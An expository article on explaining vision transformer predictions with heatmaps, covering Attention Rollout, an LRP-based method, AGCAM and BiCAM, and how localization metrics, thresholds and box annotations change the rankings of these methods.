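# Localization accuracy and perturbation tests as evaluations of vision transformer explanations

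## Vision transformers and the heatmaps that explain them

A vision transformer (ViT) is an image classifier that cuts a picture into square patches and relates them to one another through an operation called self-attention. It outputs a score for each class it can recognise, such as "zebra" or "fire engine". The scores do not show which parts of the picture produced them, so researchers compute heatmaps, overlays that give each patch or pixel a number for its importance to one prediction. The many methods for computing heatmaps often disagree about the same picture and model. Researchers usually rank the methods by two tests. A localization test compares the heatmap with the position of the labelled object, and a perturbation test removes parts of the image in the order given by the heatmap and records how the class score changes. Judging either test requires knowing how the classifier computes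 its scores and which parts of that computation each method uses.

### From pixels to a class score

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the ViT design. Its "Base" model has 12 layers and 86 million parameters. The heatmap methods described below are usually tested on this model, with 16-pixel patches and an input of 224 by 224 pixels.

A 224 × 224 pixel image divides into 14 × 14 = 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels. Each patch holds 768 numbers, because every pixel has three colour values, and a learned linear map turns these into a vector of length 768, the patch's token. The model adds to each patch's token a learned vector that encodes the patch's position. It also puts a [CLS] token at the front, which belongs to no part of the image and is used to gather information from the patches. In total, 197 tokens enter the first layer.

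In self-attention, every token produces a query, a key and a value, all of them vectors. The score s between token i and token j is the dot product of i's query with j's key, divided by a constant. The softmax function then turns the scores in row i into positive weights that sum to one:

A(i, j) = exp(s(i, j)) / Σₘ exp(s(i, m))

Token i receives the sum of all the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. Each layer of ViT-Base does this in 12 parallel "heads", each with its own queries, keys and values, and then mixes the results. With 12 layers, one image yields 12 × 12 = 144 attention matrices, each 197 by 197. After attention, a small feed-forward network (the MLP) processes each token separately.

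Both steps add their output to what was there before instead of replacing it. If z is the set of tokens entering a layer and LN is a rescaling step called layer normalization, the layer computes

z′ = attention(LN(z)) + z, and then z″ = MLP(LN(z′)) + z′

The added z and z′ are the skip connections. They carry each token's earlier content forward regardless of the attention weights, and a method that uses only those weights does not account for this.

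After the last layer, a linear classifier computes the class scores from the [CLS] token alone. Anything a patch contributes to a class score must therefore have entered the [CLS] token through the [CLS] row of some layer's attention matrix, either directly or through other patches. This is why nearly all the methods below end by reading off a [CLS] row.

### From 196 numbers to a picture

A heatmap method for ViT-Base produces 197 values, one per token. The [CLS] token doesn't correspond to any part of the image, so the method discards its value, arranges the other 196 in the 14 by 14 grid of patches, and enlarges the grid to 224 by 224 by interpolation. Leem and Seo (2024), in *Attention Guided CAM*, also rescale each map so that its smallest value becomes 0 and its largest 1. The resulting heatmap has 50,176 pixels but is computed from only 196 values, and its smooth contours come from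 the interpolation. An object much thinner than a 16-pixel patch therefore cannot get a sharp outline, however good the method is.

Another, subtler limit is that attention mixes the tokens at every layer, so by layer 10 the token at the top left of the grid may hold a good deal of information from the bottom right. Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, stress that putting tokens back on the grid is a step for display and does not imply that the transformer represents space that way internally.

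Heatmaps also differ in whether they depend on the class being explained. For a photograph of an elephant beside a zebra, a class-specific heatmap for "elephant" should differ from one for "zebra", while a class-agnostic heatmap is the same for both. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, observed that several methods whose formulas include the class still return nearly the same heatmap for each of two objects, so including the class in the formula does not guarantee a class-specific heatmap.

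### Attention Rollout

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, began with the mixing problem. In the upper layers each token already holds a blend of many inputs, so a large weight on token j there does not mean that the content came from input j. Attention Rollout traces the blend back to the input. If one ignores the value vectors and the MLP, the skip connection turns a layer into z + Az = (I + A)z, where I is the identity matrix. Abnar and Zuidema average A over the heads, halve the sum so that each row still adds up to one, and multiply across layers:

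Âₗ = ½ I + ½ meanₕ(Aₗ)

Rollout = Â₁₂ · Â₁₁ · … · Â₁

Layer 12 is nearest the output. Each entry of the product sums over every path from an input token to an output token, with the weights along each path multiplied together. The heatmap is the [CLS] row of this product.

A toy model with two layers and two patches, a and b, shows the effect. Let the rows of Â₁, in the order [CLS], a, b, be (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) for [CLS], (0.05, 0.75, 0.2) for a and (0.05, 0.05, 0.9) for b, and let the [CLS] row of Â₂ be (0.6, 0.1, 0.3). Patch a gets 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.27. Patch b gets 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.35. Layer 2 alone would have rated b three times as high as a. Rollout cuts the ratio to 1.3, because the [CLS] token had already taken in a good share of a in layer 1. (Some versions leave out the halving. For 12 layers this multiplies the whole map by 2¹² and changes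 nothing once the map is rescaled.)

The original evidence for attention rollout comes from text. Abnar and Zuidema took a six-layer transformer that predicted whether a verb should be singular or plural, deleted words one at a time, and compared the effect on the prediction with each word's attention-based importance. The rank correlation was 0.71 for rollout and 0.29 for the last layer's raw attention. On a sentiment classifier, where they used input gradients for the comparison, both correlations were close to zero (0.13 and 0.09). They also warned that rollout rests on many simplifying assumptions. Dosovitskiy and colleagues still used it for the attention maps in the original ViT paper, and it has been a standard baseline since.

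The rollout formula doesn't include a class, so the map is class-agnostic. It also ignores sign, so evidence for a class and evidence against it add up when they should cancel, as Chefer and colleagues point out. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats rollout as a description of how attention spreads information, not of how the model's internal states evolve. Rollout also assumes that every token can attend to every other. According to *HiLRP* (2026), it is undefined for later designs such as Swin, which restrict attention to local windows.

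### The LRP-based method

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), an older technique for neural networks, assigns a relevance of 1 to the class being explained and 0 to every other class, then passes relevance backwards layer by layer. Each unit divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. If two inputs contributed 6 and 4 to an output of 10, they receive 60% and 40% of its relevance. The total relevance stays the same at every layer.

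The proportional rule causes problems in two parts of a transformer. The first is the skip connection, which adds two quantities that may have opposite signs. If they are 100 and −99, the output is 1, and the rule assigns them relevances of 100 and −99, which still sum to 1 but are far larger than the other relevances. The second is the product of attention weights and values. Both factors depend on the image, and the rule credits each with the full amount, so the total doubles. Chefer and colleagues fixed both problems with a normalization that divides the incoming relevance between the two sides according to their absolute size. In the skip-connection example, the relevances become about 0.503 and 0.497.

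The LRP-based method, which its creators published at a conference in 2021, then combines relevance with gradients. For each layer l it computes

Āₗ = I + meanₕ((∇Aₗ ⊙ Rₗ)⁺)

and multiplies the results across layers, as rollout does:

C = Ā₁₂ · Ā₁₁ · … · Ā₁

Here ∇A is the gradient of the class score with respect to the attention weights, or how much the score would change if a weight rose slightly. R is the relevance assigned to each weight, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and ⁺ sets negative results to zero. The heatmap is again the [CLS] row. This method replaces rollout's attention weights with a quantity that depends on the class, and it removes negative contributions before averaging over heads. Like rollout, it multiplies across layers and traces back mixed tokens.

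Propagated relevance may matter less than it seems. In *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, a follow-up for models that combine images and text, Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021) replaced the propagated relevance R with the plain attention weights A and kept the rest of the expression. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) instead extended the propagation to assign relevance to the position vectors, which earlier versions left out.

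### AGCAM, and why it replaces softmax

AGCAM, short for Attention Guided CAM, is Leem and Seo's method. It descends from Grad-CAM, a technique for convolutional networks that weights a network's internal feature maps by their gradients for a class and adds them up. AGCAM takes attention as the feature map. For class c,

L = Σₗ Σₕ sigmoid(s) ⊙ (α)⁺

where s is the [CLS] row of attention scores before softmax, and α is the gradient of the class score with respect to the softmax weights in that row, followed back along the skip connections. The sum runs over all 12 layers and all 12 heads. The method is class-specific because α depends on c.

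AGCAM adds the layers' contributions instead of multiplying them. A patch gets credit when the [CLS] token draws on the token at that position, even if that token has already absorbed information from other patches. AGCAM therefore doesn't trace information back to its source patches, which was the purpose of rollout, and it relies on each token still mostly representing its original patch.

The sigmoid is meant to correct a visible defect in heatmaps from Attention Rollout and the LRP-based method, which often show isolated bright spots on plain background, such as empty sky. Leem and Seo attribute the spots to softmax. Patches of uniform background can have high attention scores because they resemble one another, and softmax exaggerates the highest of these scores in every layer. The sigmoid, 1 / (1 + exp(−s)), acts on each score s separately and levels off near 1.

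Some invented numbers show how strong the effect is. Suppose that in one head a single background patch scores 6, fifty patches on the object score 2, and the remaining 146 tokens score 0. After softmax the background patch has a weight of 0.44 and each object patch 0.008. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the object patches sit at 0.016, practically invisible beside the peak. After the sigmoid the values are 0.998 for the peak, 0.88 for the object and 0.5 for the rest, and rescaling puts the object patches at 0.77. With equal gradients everywhere, a viewer who keeps only values above one half would see one patch in the softmax map and 51 in the sigmoid map. Yet the order of the patches is the same in both, since both functions rise with the score. (In a full AGCAM map the order can change, because the method multiplies by gradients and sums over 144 heads.)

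The classifier still uses softmax, and AGCAM applies the sigmoid only when drawing the map. A strict gradient with respect to the sigmoid values would therefore contain an extra factor, roughly S(1 − S) / G(1 − G), where S is the softmax weight and G the sigmoid value. Leem and Seo drop this factor because they assume that attention scores vary smoothly, which would make it close to 1. In the example above, it is about 100 for the peak, 0.08 for an object patch and 0.004 for the rest. The assumption fails when there is a peak, which is the case AGCAM was built for. AGCAM is therefore better understood as a deliberate smoothing of the model's attention than as an exact account of its gradients.

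BiCAM, a later method from Su and Luo's *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026), achieves a similar smoothing in a different way. It keeps softmax but first divides the scores by a "temperature" T, which flattens the weights. It also uses the value vectors, draws on only the last 8 of the 12 layers, and keeps negative contributions, so a map can show evidence against a class as well as for it. The results depend heavily on T. With the same classifier on one set of photographs, the overlap between map and object (on a scale from 0 to 1) was 0.105 at T = 1 (ordinary softmax), 0.370 at T = 2 and 0.206 at T = 3.

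Softmax may not be the only cause of the bright spots. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found that in many trained ViTs, about 2 percent of tokens have vectors roughly ten times as long as the others. These long tokens mostly fall on background patches that look like their neighbours. A simple classifier identified the position of a long token correctly 23 percent of the time, compared with 42 percent for an ordinary token. But when it had to name the type of an aircraft from a single token, it was right 79 percent of the time with a long token and 17 percent with an ordinary one. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the model reuses uninformative patches to store information about the whole image. When they trained models with spare tokens for this storage, called registers, the long tokens disappeared and the attention maps became smoother. In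 *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang and Dravid (2025) traced the long tokens to a small set of neurons and obtained similar results without retraining.

Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) re-tested this in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* and found long tokens in smaller models as well. They also found attention peaks on tokens of ordinary length, so storage does not account for every peak. None of this settles what causes the spots in Leem and Seo's maps, which come from a different trained model. But if the [CLS] token does fetch stored information from a patch of sky, the peak is accurate about the token there and misleading about the sky's pixels. Smoothing it away would make the map look better but remove a trace of how the model works.

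### Four simpler methods

Four other methods appear in later comparisons, mostly in the form that Chefer and colleagues gave them. Raw attention shows the [CLS] row of the last layer's attention. The ViT version of Grad-CAM weights each head's [CLS] row in the last attention layer by that head's average gradient for the class, then sums the rows. Full LRP passes relevance back to the input image under the older rules, without the new normalization. Partial LRP stops at the last layer's attention matrix and shows the relevance there.

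Grad-CAM can be adapted to ViTs in several ways, so a poor score for it on a ViT applies only to the adaptation tested. Wall and colleagues audited 175 papers that apply Grad-CAM or a close relative to ViTs and found that most do not fully specify how they adapted it. They list six places in a transformer layer where the "feature map" could come from, and a widely used software library uses a different one than Chefer and colleagues do.

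### Faithfulness and plausibility

Many methods produce different maps for the same prediction, and choosing the one that looks right can be a mistake. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its prediction. An explanation can have one without the other. Suppose a classifier recognises boats mainly by the water around them. Most viewers will find an unfaithful heatmap that covers the boat convincing, and will think a faithful one that covers the water is wrong.

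Jacovi and Goldberg, writing about language models, give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation of it. If the explanation is persuasive but unfaithful, the judge trusts reasoning the model never used, which may be worse than having no explanation. They add that people's success in working with an explanation is weak evidence that it is faithful. If a system highlighted random meaningful words when its answer was right and random punctuation when it was wrong, users would soon learn when to trust the answer, although the highlighted words had no part in producing it.

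Jacovi and Goldberg derive rules for testing from this. A test of faithfulness should not rely on human judgement of the explanation's quality, since people who could tell whether it was faithful would already understand the model. Nor should it use human-made labels for the right answer, because these reflect people's beliefs about what the model should do. A tester can instead treat a heatmap as a claim that some parts of the input mattered more than others, and check the claim by erasing those parts. Even this assumes that the parts contribute independently of one another, which Jacovi and Goldberg note without endorsing. They also expect no method to be perfectly faithful, because any explanation simplifies, so they propose asking how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts both the distinction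 and this graded view.

Chefer and colleagues acknowledged that researchers had not agreed on what a heatmap for an image should show. It could cover all the pixels of the object, which suits later uses and pleases viewers, or only the few places that tipped the prediction towards its label. They left the question open and reported results on both kinds of benchmark. The localization test checks whether the heatmap falls on the object, while the perturbation test checks whether it marks what the model used.

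## How a heatmap is scored for localization

The localization test comes from the older computer vision problem of finding objects with a model that was never given their positions. An ordinary object detector learns from images in which people have drawn a box around every object, which takes a lot of time. *Weakly Supervised Object Localization and Detection* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2021) surveys methods that instead use training images with only class labels. The supervision is "weak" because a label such as "boat" doesn't give the object's position. Zhang and colleagues point out that a model trained this way also cannot determine whether the label refers to one distinctive part, the whole object, or the object with some of its surroundings.

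The vision transformer learns from images and class labels, and the heatmap method receives the trained model, an image and a class. The tester uses boxes or outlines drawn by people only to score the finished heatmap.

### Class activation mapping

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, showed how much position a classifier can pick up from labels alone. They worked with convolutional networks whose last layer produces a set of feature maps fₖ(p), where p is a position in the image. The network pools each map into one number by averaging over all positions, and the class score is a weighted sum of these numbers. Leaving out constants, one can swap the order of the two sums:

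S = Σₖ wₖ Σₚ fₖ(p) = Σₚ M(p), where M(p) = Σₖ wₖ fₖ(p)

M is the class activation map, the "CAM" in AGCAM's name. Its values add up exactly to the class score, so each one is that position's contribution. (AGCAM's map has no such property.)

Zhou and colleagues turned the map into a box by keeping every position above 20 percent of the map's maximum, taking the largest connected region and drawing the tightest box around it. On ImageNet, which contains photographs in 1,000 classes, an image counted as an error if none of the network's five guesses had both the right class and a box whose IoU with the annotated box was at least 0.5. The best network failed on 42.9 percent of the test images, or 37.1 percent with a more elaborate rule for choosing boxes, which they adopted because it helped on the validation images. AlexNet, an older network trained with boxes, failed on 34.2 percent, and a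 box-trained version of their own architecture failed on 26.7 percent. On CUB-200, which contains photographs of 200 bird species, the method located the bird in 41.0 percent of the images, compared with 5.5 percent expected by chance.

"Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization" also compares networks that pool each feature map by its maximum and by its average. The max-pooling network classified about as well (35.6 percent error against 35.0) but located objects slightly worse (57.8 percent error against 56.4, with one guess). The paper's explanation is that the average rises when the network responds to every part of the object, whereas the maximum needs only one part. How much of an object a heatmap covers therefore depends on how the model learned to classify as well as on the heatmap method.

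*TS-CAM* (2021) applied this kind of localization to vision transformers by combining class information from the patch tokens with a class-agnostic attention map. It beat convolutional class activation mapping by 7.1 percent on ImageNet and 27.1 percent on CUB-200.

### AGCAM's procedure

Leem and Seo used localization to compare explanation methods, and others have since used their 2024 procedure as a template. The procedure for each dataset is as follows.

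1. Discard every image that the model classifies wrongly, on the ground that its heatmap is unreliable.
2. Compute the 14 × 14 heatmap for the labelled class and enlarge it to 224 × 224 pixels.
3. Rescale the values to run from 0 to 1: v′ = (v − min) / (max − min).
4. Keep the pixels whose rescaled value exceeds 0.5.
5. Group the kept pixels that touch one another and draw a box round each group.
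6. Compare the result with the annotated box.

Step 3 makes the cut in step 4 relative to each map. A value of 0.5 is halfway between the map's coldest and hottest pixels, so a single very hot patch pushes the other values towards zero. Some pixels also always pass the cut, even if the method found hardly any evidence for the class. Zhou and colleagues' cut of 20 percent includes far more pixels, and the choice of cut affects the scores.

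The comparison sorts the pixels into four groups. True positives (TP) lie in both the marked region and the annotated box, false positives (FP) only in the marked region, false negatives (FN) only in the annotated box, and true negatives (TN) in neither. Five scores follow from the four counts:

- Pixel accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + FP + FN + TN)
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP)
- Recall = TP / (TP + FN)
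- IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN)
- Dice, or F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Precision is the share of the marked region that lies on the object, and recall is the share of the object that the region covers. IoU cannot exceed either of them, so a low value may mean that the region extends beyond the object, covers too little of it, or both. Dice, which is the same as F1, adds little to IoU because for a single image IoU = F1 / (2 − F1), so the two always rank maps in the same order. Unlike the other metrics, pixel accuracy gives credit for background left unmarked. If the object fills a quarter of the picture, an empty region scores 0.75.

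A small grid makes the effect of the cut visible. Let the object fill the four cells at the top left:

```
1.00  0.45  0  0
0.40  0.40  0  0
0     0     0  0
0     0     0  0
```

All the heat is on the object, and every object cell is hotter than every background cell. But the 0.5 threshold keeps only the cell with value 1.0, so TP = 1, FP = 0, FN = 3 and TN = 12. Precision is 1, recall is 0.25, IoU is 0.25, Dice is 0.4 and pixel accuracy is 0.81.

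Suppose another method gives all four object cells 1.0 and also gives 0.6 to four background cells next to them. The cut keeps eight cells, half of them background. Precision falls to 0.5, recall rises to 1, and IoU doubles to 0.5, but pixel accuracy falls from 0.81 to 0.75. A tester who looked only at IoU would prefer this map, despite its heat on the background.

### AGCAM's results

Leem and Seo ran the procedure with the same ViT-Base architecture on three datasets: the ImageNet validation set, Pascal VOC 2012 (everyday photographs) and CUB-200. For VOC, they reported scores separately for images with one labelled class and images with several. The scores are averages over images, so IoU and Dice in the table do not satisfy the formula that links them for a single image.

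| Dataset | Method | IoU | Precision | Recall | Dice | Pixel accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Attention Rollout | 0.36 | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| | LRP-based method | 0.20 | 0.91 | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.59 |
| | AGCAM | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| VOC, one class | Attention Rollout | 0.16 | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.56 |
| | LRP-based method | 0.16 | 0.77 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.58 |
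| | AGCAM | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| CUB-200 | Attention Rollout | 0.31 | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| | LRP-based method | 0.20 | 0.97 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.70 |
| | AGCAM | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| VOC, several classes | Attention Rollout | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.69 |
| | LRP-based method | 0.12 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.73 |
| | AGCAM | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

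AGCAM has the highest IoU on every dataset, by a wide margin. The LRP-based method's IoU on ImageNet is low because it marks only a small part of the object, not because it marks the wrong place. Its precision is 0.91, the best of the three methods, but its recall is 0.22. As in the 4 × 4 grid, the marked region is small and almost entirely on the object. On CUB-200, 97 percent of the marked region is on the bird, but only 20 percent of the bird's box is marked. These results are consistent with Leem and Seo's description of the method as highlighting a small, conspicuous part of the object. Whether marking a small part is a fault depends on what the classifier used, which the annotated box doesn't show.

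The figures also allow a rough estimate of how large the boxes are. If a box covers a share g of the picture, the wrongly sorted pixels consist of g(1 − R) missed ones and gR(1 − P)/P wrongly marked ones, where P is precision and R is recall. Solving for g gives

g = (1 − pixel accuracy) / (1 − 2R + R/P)

This is exact for one image and approximate for averages, but the three ImageNet rows give similar values (0.54, 0.51 and 0.53), so the boxes cover about half of a typical picture. Each method marks a share gR/P of the picture, which is about 12 percent for the LRP-based method, 34 percent for Attention Rollout and 40 percent for AGCAM.

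IoU scores need to be compared with g, because a useless map that marked the entire picture would have an IoU equal to g. On ImageNet that is about 0.52, the same as AGCAM's score, and on single-class VOC images it is about 0.5, against AGCAM's 0.53. AGCAM's precision shows that it is clearly better than such a map, at 0.83 on ImageNet and 0.82 on VOC, where the useless map would get about 0.5. On CUB-200 the boxes are smaller (g is just under 0.4), so AGCAM's IoU of 0.58 is enough to show the difference.

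Multi-class images are the hardest, because a map for "dog" has to avoid the person beside the dog. Attention Rollout returns the same map for both classes. Its precision of 0.31 is hardly better than choosing pixels at random, since by the same estimate the boxes cover between 25 and 31 percent of these images. AGCAM keeps its recall (0.64), but its precision drops considerably, to 0.58. Pixel accuracy differs little between the methods here (0.69, 0.73 and 0.75), because most of each image is background and leaving it unmarked counts as correct.

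Leem and Seo also scored four simpler methods on ImageNet. Raw attention reached an IoU of 0.09, Grad-CAM 0.07, partial LRP 0.23 and full LRP 0.26. Full LRP therefore ranks above the LRP-based method (0.20), but its precision (0.49), recall (0.51) and pixel accuracy (0.50) are about the same as tossing a coin for every pixel. I would not trust a ranking by IoU alone that puts full LRP above a method with a precision of 0.91.

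BiCAM shows the opposite pattern to the LRP-based method. In 2026, Su and Luo used Leem and Seo's rescaling and cut on ImageNet and reported an IoU of 0.54 for BiCAM, against 0.52 for AGCAM. BiCAM's recall was 0.93, but its precision was only 0.59, and its pixel accuracy was 0.63, against AGCAM's 0.73. By the estimate above, BiCAM marks about 80 percent of the picture. Su and Luo attribute this broad coverage to the negative values their map keeps, and step 3 shows how these can have that effect. If a map runs from −1 to 0.8, a patch that contributed nothing has the value 0, which rescaling turns into 1/1.8 = 0.56. This is above the cut, so the patch counts as part of the object.

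Su and Luo avoided the problem on VOC and on COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes, by scoring the positive part of the map separately. BiCAM's IoU was then 0.37 on VOC and 0.30 on COCO, compared with 0.36 and 0.28 for AGCAM. Precision was no longer the weak point, at 0.55 for BiCAM and 0.42 for AGCAM on COCO. Su and Luo also compared the negative part with the other objects in the scene and got an IoU of 0.26 on VOC and 0.11 on COCO.

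### Scores without a cut-off

Several other scores compare a heatmap with a box or an outline without first converting the heatmap into a region. IoU and these scores each use different criteria for a good heatmap.

The **pointing game** uses only the hottest point of the map. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016), which introduced the test, counts a hit if that point lies on an object of the named class and a miss otherwise. It computes hits / (hits + misses) for each class and averages over classes. It also widens each object by 15 pixels to make the test fair to very coarse maps.

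A high score may be weak evidence of good localization when objects are large and central. Always pointing at the image center scores 69.5 percent on VOC 2007. It scores 42.6 percent on the harder images in that set, where the object covers less than a quarter of the image and another class is present, and 27.7 percent on COCO.

The same work shows that a change to a heatmap method can improve pointing while making coverage worse. One of its methods computes a map for "elephant" and subtracts a map for "not elephant", which leaves only the most distinctive places. With the GoogLeNet architecture, the subtraction raised pointing accuracy on VOC from 79.3 to 85.1 percent. But it also raised the error rate for drawing a box around the main object in ImageNet pictures from 38.7 to 57.0 percent, even though each version used a threshold tuned for it on separate images.

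Relevance Mass Accuracy (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020, *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*) is the share of a map's heat that falls inside the object's outline or box. For a map without negative values, it is the sum of the values inside divided by the sum over the whole picture. A map can score well without covering the object, since putting all the heat on a single object pixel gives a perfect 1.

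The share of heat inside the object also depends on faint background heat, which can add up because the background is usually large. Suppose a bird covers 20 of the 196 patches, each with the value 0.8, and the other 176 patches each have the value 0.15. A threshold of 0.5 would select exactly the bird's patches. But the heat totals 16 on the bird and 26.4 on the background, so the share inside the bird is only 0.38.

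Real maps can put most of their heat on the background. *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification* (Kibria and Lafond, 2026) measured the share of heat on the background for a ViT-B/16 trained to classify the CUB-200 birds. It was 0.61 for Attention Rollout and 0.69 for a gradient-weighted rollout inspired by the LRP-based method, which leaves only 0.39 and 0.31 on the bird. Leem and Seo's precisions on the same dataset were much higher, at 0.84 and 0.97. The models and methods are not identical, and Kibria and Lafond used the bird's outline where Leem and Seo used its box, but much of the gap probably comes from faint heat that a threshold removes.

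Kibria and Lafond also compared the average heat around annotated parts, such as the beak and wings, with the average over the rest of the bird. The ratio was 1.10 for Attention Rollout and 1.13 for the gradient-weighted version, so neither method concentrated much heat on the parts. The background shares fell to 0.56 and 0.61 when the encoder was first trained to produce captions instead of labels.

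**Average precision.** Instead of choosing one cut, the tester lowers it through every value in the map and records precision P and recall R at each step n:

AP = Σₙ (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) Pₙ

The score depends only on the order of the pixels' heatmap values. It is 1 if every object pixel has a higher value than every background pixel, by any margin. Rescaling the values without changing their order leaves the score unchanged, so a method can't improve it merely by flattening its heatmap's peaks.

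**Relevance Rank Accuracy**, also proposed by Arras and colleagues, is the fraction of the map's K hottest pixels that lie on the object, where K is the number of pixels in the object. It again depends only on how the pixels rank, but it ignores the order within the top K and among the remaining pixels.

Arras and colleagues object to IoU because it favours maps that cover the whole object, even though a classifier may well rely on only part of it. They present their two scores as free of this defect. The share of heat is free of it, but rank accuracy is only partly so, since a perfect score requires the K hottest pixels to fill the object exactly.

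The two invented 4 × 4 maps show how far the scores can diverge. A third map has object cells with values of 0.9, 0.45, 0.40 and 0.40, and a bright spot of 1.0 in one background cell.

| Map | IoU at 0.5 | Pointing game | Share of heat inside | Average precision | Rank accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hot object cell, three cooler | 0.25 | hit | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Whole object hot, heat spills over | 0.50 | hit | 0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
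| Hottest cell on the background | 0.20 | miss | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.75 |

The spilling map ranks highest by IoU, with the other two only 0.05 apart, but lowest by share of heat. The two order-based scores are the same for the first two maps but lower for the map with the stray peak, which the pointing game counts as a complete failure.

Rank accuracy also has a baseline: a random ordering of the pixels has an average score equal to the share of the picture that the object covers. In *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, Cedro and Chlebus (2026) tested ViT-B/16 and the larger ViT-L/16 on a two-class task with pet photographs. Both models classified almost perfectly. Across five heatmap methods, including Grad-CAM and plain gradients but not AGCAM or the LRP-based method, rank accuracy ranged from 0.31 to 0.35. The animals cover 29.7 percent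 of the picture on average, so the maps were barely better than random orderings.

Cedro and Chlebus proposed another score for maps with both positive and negative values. It averages the share of positive heat that falls inside the outline and the share of negative heat that falls outside it. Random signed heat scores 0.5, and on the pet photographs the signed maps of both transformers stayed within 0.01 of that. Grad-CAM's map has no negative values, so its score is half the share of heat inside the outline. It scored 0.155 on the smaller transformer and 0.158 on the larger, close to the score of about 0.15 that a uniform map would get on these pictures. Cedro and Chlebus, however, set the baseline for maps without negative values at 0 and regard Grad-CAM's results as clearly above it.

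## How thresholds, boxes and image selection change the localization score

In the 4 × 4 example above, the cut at 0.5 gave the first map an IoU of only 0.25, although all its heat was on the object. Cutting the same map at its mean raises the IoU to 1. The 16 values add up to 2.25, so the mean is 0.14, and all four object cells lie above it.

The second map, whose heat spills over onto the background, has a mean of 0.4 and keeps the same eight cells as before. Which of the two maps scores higher depends on how the tester chooses the cut:

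| Choice of cut | IoU, concentrated map | IoU, spilling map |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| The map's mean | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Best cut for each map | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Average over all cuts from 0 to 1 | 0.56 | 0.70 |

Averaging over all thresholds still gives the spilling map a higher score, because values that stay on the right side of the threshold over a wide range raise the average. The two maps score the same only at the best threshold or under average precision.

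### The same method in 2021 and 2024

Published results show a similar reversal. In 2021, Chefer and colleagues compared six methods on ImageNet-Segmentation, a set of 4,276 ImageNet photographs with outlines of the objects, and set the threshold for each map at its mean. The LRP-based method ranked first. In 2024, Leem and Seo tested the same six methods on the same ViT-Base architecture, using bounding boxes and a threshold of 0.5.

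| Method | Mean IoU, 2021 | Average precision, 2021 | IoU, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-based method | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.20 |
| Partial LRP | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| Attention Rollout | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| Raw attention | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.09 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.41 | 0.72 | 0.07 |
| Full LRP | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.26 |

The LRP-based method fell from first place to fourth, and full LRP rose from last to second. The threshold is only one possible cause, because the images and annotations also differed. Segmentation research also usually calculates "mean IoU" by averaging the IoU of the object and the background, whereas Leem and Seo scored only the object.

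The 2021 results suggest that the threshold matters a good deal. The LRP-based method led Attention Rollout by 6.5 points in mean IoU but by only 1.3 points in average precision, which doesn't depend on a threshold. The two scales aren't interchangeable, but the methods apparently differed much less in how they ranked the pixels than in which pixels passed the threshold.

The 0.5 cut may also explain part of AGCAM's lead in 2024. AGCAM's sigmoid flattens peaks, which can lift object patches above 0.5 without changing their order. On all of Leem and Seo's test sets, AGCAM has both higher precision and higher recall than Attention Rollout. A lower cut would raise Rollout's recall but would normally reduce its precision, so a different cut probably wouldn't close the gap. Compared with the LRP-based method, AGCAM has higher recall but lower precision on ImageNet and CUB-200, so a lower cut might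 close that gap.

### Tuning on the boxes

Researchers who build localization methods faced this problem earlier. It was worse for them because they also adjusted their methods until the boxes were accurate. Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020) argued in *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* that such adjustment is hard to avoid because class labels alone leave the task ill-posed.

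Choe and colleagues give the example of a duck on a lake. Suppose, using invented percentages, that 70 percent of all water patches in the training data come from duck pictures, but only 60 percent of webbed-foot patches do, because geese have webbed feet too. A model that has learned perfectly how strongly each kind of patch indicates the class "duck" will score water at 0.7 and feet at 0.6. Any threshold low enough to include the feet will then also include the lake. Choe and colleagues proved that, in general, a threshold can separate object from background only if every object cue indicates the class at least as strongly as every background cue. A better network can't fix this, but different data can. For example, adding many pictures of lakes without ducks would lower the score for water.

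Labels don't determine the object's extent, so developers used other information to choose a threshold. One team looked at a few example images, another ran a grid search, and several compared settings on the test set itself. Class activation mapping set its threshold at 20 percent of the map's maximum, and CutMix, a later method, set it at 15 percent.

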